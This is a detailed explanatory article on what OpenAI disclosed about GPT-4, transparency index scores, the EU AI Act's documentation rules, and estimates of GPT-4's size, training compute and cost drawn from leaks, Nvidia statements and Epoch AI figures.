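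OpenAI kept two other promises it made in the report. It had said it would soon publish ideas about AI's economic effects, and a paper on jobs appeared three days later. It had also promised more on image input, and it published a separate system card on that in September 2023.

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to share GPT-4's technical details with independent advisers, because it could have briefed them confidentially. Outside testers and government institutes have had early access to several of its models, but using a model does not by itself reveal its size or training text. The best-documented outside inspection of OpenAI's training data resulted from a lawsuit, in which lawyers for The New York Times searched the data for the newspaper's articles. If independent advisers did see GPT-4's details, either they recommended keeping them secret or OpenAI didn't follow their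 advice.

### Whether other laboratories followed

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Vice that research on large models seemed to be entering a "proprietary" phase, with other companies following OpenAI's example. Google soon disclosed less too. In 2022 it published the size of its PaLM model, 540 billion parameters, along with the number of chips and the make-up of the training text. It withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 in its May 2023 report on the model.

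OpenAI probably made it easier for other laboratories to withhold details of their models, but it wasn't the only cause. Anthropic released Claude without giving its size on the same day that GPT-4 came out, so it can't have been copying the GPT-4 report. Every leading laboratory had begun to sell its models and had the same commercial reason to withhold details.

The best measurements of the trend come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023. They score each company on 100 questions about what it discloses, from the size of the model to the handling of users' data, and give one point for each satisfactory answer. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, used OpenAI as an example of declining transparency.

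| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 48 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 49 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 35 |

OpenAI, assessed on GPT-4, scored above average in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index because most of the questions weren't about how companies build their models. By the latest edition it had fallen below average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored no points for basic information about their models, including size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

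The fall in the average score overstates how much disclosure declined. Four companies added to the index in 2025 averaged 21.5. Without them the overall average would have been about 49, so their addition accounts for nearly half of the 17-point drop. The researchers also rewrote the questions and made several harder. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

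IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. IBM mainly sells to other businesses, which may want to know where the training text came from before they rely on a model. It also isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose by describing its methods. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

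### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models since GPT-2 that anyone could download. Their model card, a document similar to the system card but shorter, contains much of what the GPT-4 report left out. The larger model has 117 billion parameters in 36 layers. It is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer has 128 alternative blocks and the model uses only four of them for each token, so about 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time.

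OpenAI also wrote that training the larger model had taken 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, so in that format the run used no more than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the leaked figure for GPT-4.

Publishing the size and architecture was less of a change in policy than it seems, because anyone can count the parameters and see how the layers fit together once the weights are public. OpenAI was vaguer about the training data, which the weights don't reveal, and described it as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. Two days later it released GPT-5 without giving its size.

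Other developers of open-weight models are similarly cautious about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training-data information that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. But Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise, and the release of gpt-oss counts against that. He had left OpenAI by then, and the company evidently thought open-sourcing some models was wise. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, although the four highest-scoring models that September were all closed.

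### What European law requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has limited companies' choice about what to disclose. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, and it entitles different people to see different parts of that documentation.

| Information | Regulators, on request | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
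| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute and training time | Yes | No | No |
| Energy use | Yes, at least an estimate | No | No |
| Training method | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Type, origin and selection | Type, origin and selection | A summary |

These are nearly the same items that OpenAI withheld in 2023. The law protects trade secrets, so regulators must keep what they learn confidential, and developers can limit what they tell the companies that use their models. Developers must also notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that GPT-4 would have passed if the leaked figure is right. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

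The public gets much less. A large developer's summary of its training data has to name its main public datasets, give the amount of text within a very broad range, and list the top 10 percent of the web domains it copied from, ranked by how much it took. This would answer some of Schmidt's questions about where the text came from and help a newspaper that wants to sue, but it wouldn't let Luccioni repeat an experiment.

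Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticizes this wider shift toward private disclosure, in voluntary commitments as well as laws, arguing that it can't create the trust that public information does. But confidential disclosure is a reasonable compromise for parameter counts and training compute, because a regulator can use the figures to judge whether a model needs closer supervision without rivals seeing them. It works less well for training data, because the people with the strongest interest in that data are those who wrote the text and those who use the model.

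The law came too late to affect GPT-4, because models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By then, GPT-4 will have been unavailable for ten months.

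## Estimating GPT-4's size and training compute from outside

Most of the numbers people now quote for GPT-4's size and training compute, including 25,000 chips and a training run of 90 to 100 days, come from a single leak in July 2023. Two vaguer accounts appeared before it.

### The early rumors

Ten days after GPT-4's release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The article is about Musk's break with OpenAI, and its reporter had talked to eight people who knew that story. It gives the parameter count in one sentence, without a source, and OpenAI declined to comment. One of the eight may well have known the number, but 1 trillion could also have been a guess or loose shorthand for "more than a trillion".

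George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the first iPhone, gave a different account that June on the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. When a host suggested that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, Hotz answered that it was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, which makes 1.76 trillion in total. He added that it did "16 inferences", but didn't explain what that meant. Hotz had just said he knew only some rough numbers, and the hosts described the discussion in their notes as mostly rumor.

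Soumith Chintala, one of the founders of PyTorch, then wrote on Twitter that he might have heard the same thing, and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it out loud. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) took reactions like this as a sign that the rumor was credible. They show that people who build these systems were repeating the same description. But Hotz and Chintala may have heard it from the same person, so Chintala's comment adds little evidence that it was true.

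### The July leak

On 10 July 2023 Patel and Wong published their much more detailed account, which they said drew on many sources. In the free part, they state only that GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters and didn't use all of them for every token. Yam Peleg posted a summary of the paywalled figures on Twitter and later deleted it, but other people had already copied it.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from copies of a summary of an anonymously sourced article. One of the fullest copies is *GPT-4's details are leaked*. LMU Munich's *Leaked Details on GPT-4* repeats the numbers on a university website, which makes them look more official but adds no evidence.

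The summary also contains mistakes. It says that producing one token takes 560 trillion operations, but its parameter count implies 560 billion. Its section on training data lists RefinedWeb, a web collection that its makers in Abu Dhabi announced only after GPT-4's release. Perhaps the poster meant only that OpenAI had used something similar. The same section moves from reported figures to the poster's own theory that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand. These problems don't discredit the main numbers, but they are a good reason not to trust every detail equally.

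### How a mixture of experts works

According to both Hotz and the leak, GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary Transformer has two main parts. Attention lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. A feed-forward block, which usually holds most of the layer's parameters, then processes each token separately. This kind of model is called dense because it uses every parameter to process every token.

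A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router. For each token, the router scores the experts and picks the best few, which in GPT-4's case was reportedly two out of 16. It also gives the chosen two weights that add up to 1. The result is

output = w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the results from the two chosen experts, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the first expert has more influence on the result. The other 14 do no work on that token. The next layer has its own router and its own 16 experts, so it can make a completely different choice. With 16 experts there are 120 possible pairs in each layer.

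The word "expert" is a little misleading, because normally the router and the experts learn together during training, and nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry. This doesn't fit Hotz's description, in which OpenAI trained the same model eight times, or a suggestion in The Decoder that different teams could have worked on different parts of the network.

The leak gives each expert 111 billion parameters, counted over all 120 layers, and adds 55 billion for attention, which every token uses.

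| | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion | 1.83 trillion |
| Used for each token | 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion | 277 billion |

These are the figures that people round to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. About 15 percent of the model is active at a time.

Hotz's numbers look like a garbled version of the same design. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, close to his 220 billion, and eight such pairs come to nearly his total. His "16 inferences" could be a confused memory of 16 experts. If so, his account supports the leak to some extent, since he gave it about three weeks before the leak. But both could equally come from one person inside or near OpenAI.

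### Why OpenAI would have wanted one

The main advantage of a mixture-of-experts model is that it can have many parameters without using them all on every token. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* estimated in January 2023 that training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would take about three months on 100,000 A100s, four times as many as OpenAI reportedly had in Iowa. Training a dense GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters on the same amount of text would have needed about 6.5 times the compute of the leaked design, or about 20 months on the Iowa machine.

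Patel and Wong thought the cost of running the model mattered even more. To produce a token for one user, a dense model has to read every parameter from memory. Eight A100s together can read about 8 trillion parameters a second, so a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters could produce at most four or five tokens a second. By Patel and Wong's count, a model must produce about 8 tokens a second to keep up with human readers, and up to 33 for the fastest. A model that reads only 280 billion parameters per token could reach almost 29 a second.

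The argument is useful because anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could see roughly how fast GPT-4 wrote, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI could have raised the speed by storing the parameters in a more compact form or splitting each layer among more chips. A mixture of experts also loses some of its advantage when it serves many people at once, because their tokens go to different experts and the chips have to read more of the model. The speed makes a dense model of well over a trillion parameters unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the total was 1.8 trillion, because a dense model of a few hundred billion would fit the speed alone just as well.

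The design has drawbacks. All the experts have to stay in memory even when most are idle, and some may get far more tokens than others. According to *GPT-4's details are leaked*, research had found that 64 to 128 experts gave a lower loss than 16, but OpenAI chose 16 because a model with many experts is harder to train and may generalize less well. That was a cautious choice by later standards. Lockwood's *MAI-1* describes a newer Microsoft model, MAI-Thinking-1, which has 1 trillion parameters and 512 experts, with eight experts and only 3.5 percent of the parameters active at a time.

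### Calculating the training compute

The leaked figures allow two calculations of the training compute. One starts from the model's size and the amount of text:

6 × 280 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter for the prediction and four for the correction. In the prediction, the model multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. The correction works backward through the layers and takes two calculations of two operations each. One finds how the error depends on the parameter, so that the software can correct it. The other finds how the error depends on the number from the previous layer, so that the software can correct that layer too.

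Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, recommends counting only the active parameters in a mixture of experts. Counting all 1.8 trillion would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far too high because the idle experts do no arithmetic. The formula leaves out some of the work in attention, where the model compares each token with earlier ones. At the leaked text length of about 8,000 tokens, including that work would probably add only a few percent.

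The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, which is correct for estimating compute because training on a page twice takes twice the arithmetic. According to the leak, OpenAI used its text twice and its code four times. Without repeats, the collection would then have contained between 3 and 6.5 trillion tokens, depending on how much of it was code.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

25,000 chips × 312 trillion operations a second × 34% utilization × 95 days = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

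The 95 days are 8.2 million seconds. The two results differ by less than 1 percent.

This agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because all the inputs except the chip's speed come from the same leak, and someone may have calculated the utilization from the others. If the leaked token count had been 20 trillion, that calculation would have given a utilization of 52 percent, and the two methods would have agreed just as well.

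Still, a required utilization of 90 percent would have shown that something was badly wrong. The actual figure, 34 percent, is within the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. At best, the comparison shows that a machine of the reported size could have done the reported work in the reported time.

### How far off the figure could be

The inputs below are deliberately different from the leaked ones, to show how much the answer depends on them.

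| Method | Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Size and data, low | 220 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Size and data, leaked | 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Size and data, high | 350 billion active parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, low | 20,000 chips, 30% utilization, 90 days | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
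| Hardware, leaked | 25,000 chips, 34% utilization, 95 days | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, high | 25,000 chips, 50% utilization, 100 days | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

If the leak is broadly right, GPT-4's training compute was probably between 1.3 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger error in one input could move the estimate outside this range. For example, the hardware method gives 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if OpenAI used only 10,000 chips.

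A rough estimate is also possible without the leak. Microsoft has confirmed that it connected tens of thousands of A100s for OpenAI and delivered GPT-4's machine in 2022. Brockman dates the end of training to 8 August of that year, so the run can't have lasted much more than seven months. If it used 20,000 to 40,000 chips for two to six months at 30 to 50 percent utilization, it took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is wide, and the two-month minimum is a guess, but it contains the leaked figure and rules out figures about ten times larger or smaller.

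### What Nvidia said

The best outside support for the model's size came from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a model with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example in a keynote on 18 March 2024. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reports that Huang was talking about GPT-4. Smith and Bonshor (2024), in *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog*, recorded only that this was the size of the largest current model. By their account, the example later had the name "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture of experts). It also appears in a chart of well-known models in a 2024 Nvidia presentation by Tirumala and Wong (2024).

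Huang also put the compute at "30 billion quadrillion floating point operations", or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. He was explaining that a single chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 1,000 years to do that many, so he probably chose a round number.

His other example allows a better check. According to Smith and Bonshor, Nvidia calculated that 8,000 GPUs of the H100's generation could train the model in 90 days. Those chips could do 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time at the H100's peak 16-bit speed. They would have to average 35 percent of that speed to reach the leaked total and 49 percent to reach Huang's rounder figure, and both rates are realistic.

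Nvidia was in a good position to know, because it had supplied the GPUs for the machine and its engineers have strong reasons to learn what their largest customers are training. But Huang spoke eight months after the leak, so Nvidia could have taken the 1.8 trillion figure from the press. The leak also included an estimate for retraining GPT-4 on 8,192 H100s, suspiciously close to Nvidia's 8,000, though it gave 55 days instead of 90. Nvidia's use of the 1.8 trillion figure makes it more likely to be right, since a company would hesitate to show customers a number it knew was wrong, but this is weaker evidence than confirmation from OpenAI would be.

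Epoch AI also notes that Inflection, an AI startup in which Microsoft had invested, wrote that its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. The company had reported 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model. If the newer and better model used at least as much, GPT-4 must have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding could explain the difference between this and the leaked figure. However, Inflection may have compared its model with the public estimates of GPT-4's compute, so this evidence has the same weakness as Nvidia's.

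### Epoch AI's estimate

Researchers most often cite Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI generally prefers to calculate compute from a model's size and data, but for GPT-4 it multiplied the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, using what it calls secondhand reporting. The estimate therefore can't independently confirm those reports.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its GPT-4 estimate is uncertain, but describes the uncertainty in different ways. Its list of very large models marks the figure as "Low-precision". Its guide to methods uses GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative", the least certain grade, which means there is a 90 percent chance that the true value is within a factor of 31 of the estimate. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI's researchers put the training compute between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

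The last of these seems the most sensible. A factor of 31 in either direction would allow anything from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reported machine would have taken three days to finish the smaller amount and almost eight years to finish the larger. Neither fits what is known about the project. The grade probably sounds worse than it is because it describes whichever is least certain of the compute, the parameter count and the amount of data. Outsiders can be fairly confident about GPT-4's training compute without being confident that the model had 16 experts or was trained on 13 trillion tokens.

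All these figures cover only the final training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, once experiments, failed attempts, testing and tuning are included. The estimate was based on evidence about GPT-3, two models of similar size and Meta's computing in general. For GPT-4, it would mean a total of 2.6 to 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Image input may account for part of the extra compute. According to the leak, OpenAI added it after the main run by training on about 2 trillion more tokens, which would have taken roughly 15 percent more compute.

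### Compared with GPT-3 and later models

The leaked figures make GPT-4's training run nearly 70 times as large as GPT-3's.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (leaked) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10 times |
| Parameters used for each token | 175 billion | 280 billion | 1.6 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 13 trillion | 43 times |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 68 times |

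Most of the increase came from training on more text. GPT-4 did only 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, but it processed 43 times as many tokens. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the scaling laws. Their rule of 20 tokens per parameter was for dense models, so it is unclear how to apply it here. Applying it to GPT-4's active parameters gives 5.6 trillion tokens, and applying it to all of them gives 36 trillion. The leaked figure of 13 trillion is between the two.

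GPT-4's training run used about twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and even the lowest estimate in the earlier table exceeds it. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes passed the threshold and another 22 that may have. GPT-4 was the first of the 33 to be released. The list stops around mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now.

Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33, including GPT-4, and 14 of those figures are higher than GPT-4's. The largest is for xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta published the model's size and training data, so that figure is much more reliable than GPT-4's.

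The list puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's, although OpenAI's numbering implies ten times. If OpenAI's ratio is right, either GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP or GPT-4 used much less than the leak suggests. The first is more likely, because Epoch AI inferred GPT-4.5's compute from its test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as 5.

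OpenAI's later models didn't always take more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its training run may have been smaller than GPT-4's. GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute once OpenAI's experiments are included.

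## Estimating what GPT-4 cost

Published figures for the cost of GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million. Most rely on the same leaked chip count and training run length, so they differ mainly in which expenses they include.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $40 million | The value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity |
| $63 million | Rent for the chips during the final run, at an assumed price |
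| $78 million | Rent for the chips during the final run, at published cloud prices |
| "More than" $100 million | Unclear, because Sam Altman didn't explain it |
| $140 to $190 million | Hardware, electricity and staff for the whole project |
| $500 million | Roughly everything OpenAI spent on computing and staff in 2022 |
| $800 million | The purchase price of the whole computer |

### Renting the chips

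The best-known figure, $63 million, comes from the July 2023 leak. LongPort (2023), a brokerage site that reposted the details, gives the assumption behind it, which is that OpenAI paid about $1 for each hour it used an A100. The number of chip-hours follows from the leaked chip count and run length:

25,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 54 million chip-hours

25,000 chips × 100 days × 24 hours = 60 million chip-hours

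At $1 an hour, the run would have cost $54 to $60 million, slightly less than $63 million. Reaching $63 million would take a run of 105 days at that price, or 95 days at about $1.11 an hour, which someone probably rounded down to $1.

The assumed price of $1 an hour per A100 is a bigger problem. In January 2023, after surveying startups and larger companies, SemiAnalysis gave a baseline of about $1.50 an hour per A100 for clusters of 256. At that price, GPT-4's run would have cost $81 to $90 million. OpenAI may well have paid less, since it rented about 100 times as many chips and its supplier, Microsoft, was also its main investor. But neither company has published the price, so the $1 figure is a guess at how large the discount was.

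In 2024, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, worked with Epoch AI on a similar estimate and arrived at $78 million. For a 95-day run, that works out to about $1.37 per chip per hour. To choose such a price, Cottier and colleagues, who include members of both groups, look for what the developer's likely cloud provider charged for that chip around the time the developer would have needed it. By default they use the rate for customers who commit to three years, because the private quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below the list price.

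### Owning the chips

A rental price includes the cloud company's profit. To leave that out, Cottier and colleagues estimated what the hardware cost to buy and how much of its value the training run used up. This method, called amortization, spreads the price of equipment over its useful life.

The calculation starts with the price of one A100, which was $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies the cost per chip by 1.66, and the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,700. At that price, 25,000 chips cost $770 million, close to the published estimate of $800 million for the whole computer.

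The hardware then loses value because newer chips do more work for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assume that it loses about 28 percent of its remaining value each year. Their formula for the cost of a run is

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years of training × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at any given moment. It is higher than 28 percent because the value falls continuously, so later losses are percentages of a smaller amount.

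If GPT-4's run began in May 2022, about a year and three-quarters after buyers could first get A100s, each chip and its share of the equipment had fallen in value from $30,700 to about $17,500. A run of 95 days on 25,000 chips uses about 6,500 chip-years, for which the formula gives a cost of $37 million. Electricity adds about $3 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American industrial price in 2023, which brings the total to the published $40 million.

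A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the owner spreads the $770 million evenly over five years, 95 days come to $40 million before electricity.

On average, across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, this kind of cost divides as follows:

| Part of the final run's cost | Average share | Share of $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | $18 million |
| Rest of the servers | 29% | $12 million |
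| Network between servers | 17% | $7 million |
| Electricity | 9% | $4 million |

The run therefore used up about a twentieth of the computer's purchase price. A company that already owns such a computer and has other work for it gives up about $40 million by using it to train GPT-4, while one that has to buy the computer needs about $800 million before it can start. If the buyer has no further use for the machine, it has to sell it or take the loss. Microsoft bought the computer and OpenAI paid to use it, so OpenAI was in neither position.

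The $40 million is also very uncertain. Cottier and colleagues think the true cost is usually between 0.3 and 4 times such an estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 to $160 million. They checked their method on two models whose developers had disclosed costs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B gives a price of $2,500 an hour, or about $2 million for the run. The amortized estimate of $0.7 million and the rental estimate of $1.5 million were both too low. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, the final run cost about $1.2 million, between an amortized estimate of $0.8 million and a rental estimate of $2 million. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that $40 million is more likely to be below what OpenAI paid than above it.

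The choice of method can change which model looks more expensive. The AI Index estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, well over twice its estimate for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put Gemini Ultra at $30 million, less than their estimate for GPT-4. They valued Google's chips, which the company designs itself, at only about $5,000 each, but an outside customer would have had to pay Google's rental prices.

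### Adding the experiments and the staff

All these estimates cover only the final run, not the experiments before it or the tuning and testing afterward. They include the time OpenAI lost to breakdowns during the run, because a customer pays for rented chips whether or not they are working.

To cover those, Cottier and colleagues apply their multiplier of 1.2 to 4, with 2.2 as the middle estimate. The evidence varies a lot. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took only 14 percent as much compute as the largest one, but that figure leaves out failed runs and other experiments. Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B at about twice that of its largest run. BLOOM's developers used about 63 percent of their compute on smaller models, which makes the total 2.7 times the final run.

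With the middle estimate, GPT-4's hardware cost rises from nearly $40 million to about $90 million. It is debatable whether the total should include GPT-3.5, which was a test run for GPT-4 but also became a successful product. The training for image input more clearly belongs in it. If the leak is accurate, that training took another 8 or 9 million chip-hours, which would cost $9 to $13 million at the two rental prices.

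Cottier and colleagues estimate staff costs from the list of contributors. They count 284 people for GPT-4. Their middle estimate assumes that each spent 20 percent of a full-time job on it and that a full-time employee cost $330,000 a year, including benefits and shares in the company. That is equivalent to 57 full-time employees, who together would cost about $19 million a year, or $37 million over two years.

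They applied this method to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among the four.

| Share of total development cost | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research and development staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

If $90 million is 47 to 64 percent of the total, developing GPT-4 cost $140 to $190 million. The lower end is more likely, because the lowest hardware share, 47 percent, is probably that of Gemini Ultra, which had the highest staff share.

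The staff estimate is the weakest part. Twenty percent of a full-time job seems reasonable for someone who spent a few afternoons trying to make the model misbehave, but much too low for the people who led pre-training. The pay figures come largely from Google software engineers and from averages across AI companies. OpenAI's true staff cost for GPT-4 could easily have been twice the estimate.

### Data, raters and testing

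Cottier and colleagues also leave out the data center building and the cost of obtaining training data. OpenAI has never said what it paid for the text it licensed. Excluding later lawsuits, data was probably a small part of the total cost, because copying public web pages is cheap compared with renting 25,000 chips.

The human raters were probably a small expense too. OpenAI hasn't published how many there were or what they were paid, but a hundred people working full-time for seven months at $30 an hour would cost about $3.6 million. The only known figure for this kind of work is about $200,000, which *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 as the total value of OpenAI's contracts with Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labeled violent and abusive text.

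Testing took a lot of time but fairly little computing. The main expense of the seven months before the release was probably the salaries of OpenAI's staff, most of which the company would have paid anyway. At the 2022 rate, seven months of payroll for the whole company came to about $52 million, but many employees were working on other things.

### OpenAI's budget for 2022

OpenAI's total spending gives a rough upper limit for what GPT-4 cost the company in 2022. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported figures from documents that *Fortune* had seen. OpenAI expected to spend $416.45 million on computing and data that year, $89.31 million on staff (excluding stock options), and $38.75 million on other operations. It expected less than $30 million in revenue.

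The three expenses add up to $544.5 million. The documents list the same amount as the projected loss, which apparently doesn't account for revenue. The projection was close to the actual loss, which SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Information, put at $540 million, about double the previous year's.

At $1 to $1.50 per chip-hour, GPT-4's final run would have cost 13 to 22 percent of the $416 million. If the whole project used 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, it would have cost 29 to 48 percent, although some of that work took place in 2021 and 2023. The rest of the money had to cover the image generator DALL-E 2, the models OpenAI's customers were already using, other research and the first month of ChatGPT.

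One outside estimate puts GPT-4's cost much higher, at about half a billion dollars. This includes everything a company must spend to create such a model, including the full price of the hardware and the running costs during development. The estimate is 80 percent hardware, 18 percent staff and 2 percent power. These shares come mostly from the 2022 budget, in which computing, data and staff totaled $506 million, 18 percent of it for staff.

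The price of the hardware gives a similar total. At $15,000 each, 25,000 A100s cost $375 million. If GPUs are 70 percent of the hardware cost, the whole computer costs about $540 million. Cottier and colleagues reach $800 million mainly because their figures imply that GPUs are only about half of the cost.

Half a billion dollars is a sensible estimate of how much money a new competitor would have needed in 2022. It is too high as an estimate of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4 that year, because it would leave almost nothing for the company's other work.

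### "More than" $100 million

Altman gave OpenAI's only public figure for the cost. When asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more than that but didn't elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

If Altman meant only the rent for a 95-day final run on 25,000 chips, OpenAI paid more than $1.75 per chip-hour, which seems too much for such a large customer. His figure more likely included the cost of at least some experiments and staff. The estimate of $140 to $190 million for the whole project fits his answer well, but so does $500 million, because "more than" sets no upper limit. He also had little reason to be exact, and a high number might have discouraged competitors.

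Patel and Wong argued in July 2023 that the cost of training had become irrelevant to companies like these, calling tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars trivial. That was true for Microsoft and Google. But $63 million was more than twice OpenAI's expected revenue for 2022, so it could afford GPT-4 only because investors, above all Microsoft, were willing to cover its losses.

### Where the computing went in 2024

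OpenAI's later spending is better documented. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion that OpenAI described as training compute and about $2 billion for research.

These amounts come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. The research figure is also partly a guess, because the documents listed $1 billion as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed that meant two years.

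Epoch AI then estimated the final training runs of the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The most important was GPT-4.5.

| GPT-4.5's final run | Low inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

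The true cost is very unlikely to be at either end of the range, because all three inputs would have to be low or all three high. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. GPT-4o, the video generator Sora and the other released models would add several hundred million dollars at most. More than half of the money therefore went to experiments, failed runs and models that OpenAI hadn't released.

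This doesn't mean that GPT-4's experiments cost several times as much as its final run, because OpenAI had many more projects in 2024 than in 2022, including video and its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But even in 2022, the final run accounted for only 13 to 22 percent of the computing budget. Quoting $63 million as the price of GPT-4 therefore leaves out most of what OpenAI was paying for computing at the time.

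### Cheaper to match, dearer to lead

A developer can now train a model as good as GPT-4 for much less than OpenAI spent. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it scored higher than the original GPT-4 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Alpha One Index's *AI Model Training Cost Index* puts V3's training cost at about $5.5 million, less than a tenth of GPT-4's $63 million. That covers 2.7 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

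The two numbers are fairly comparable because both are rental prices for the final run. DeepSeek used about one-twentieth as many chip-hours, though its chips were faster and cost about $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote in its report that the $5.5 million excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people wrongly took it to be the cost of the whole project.

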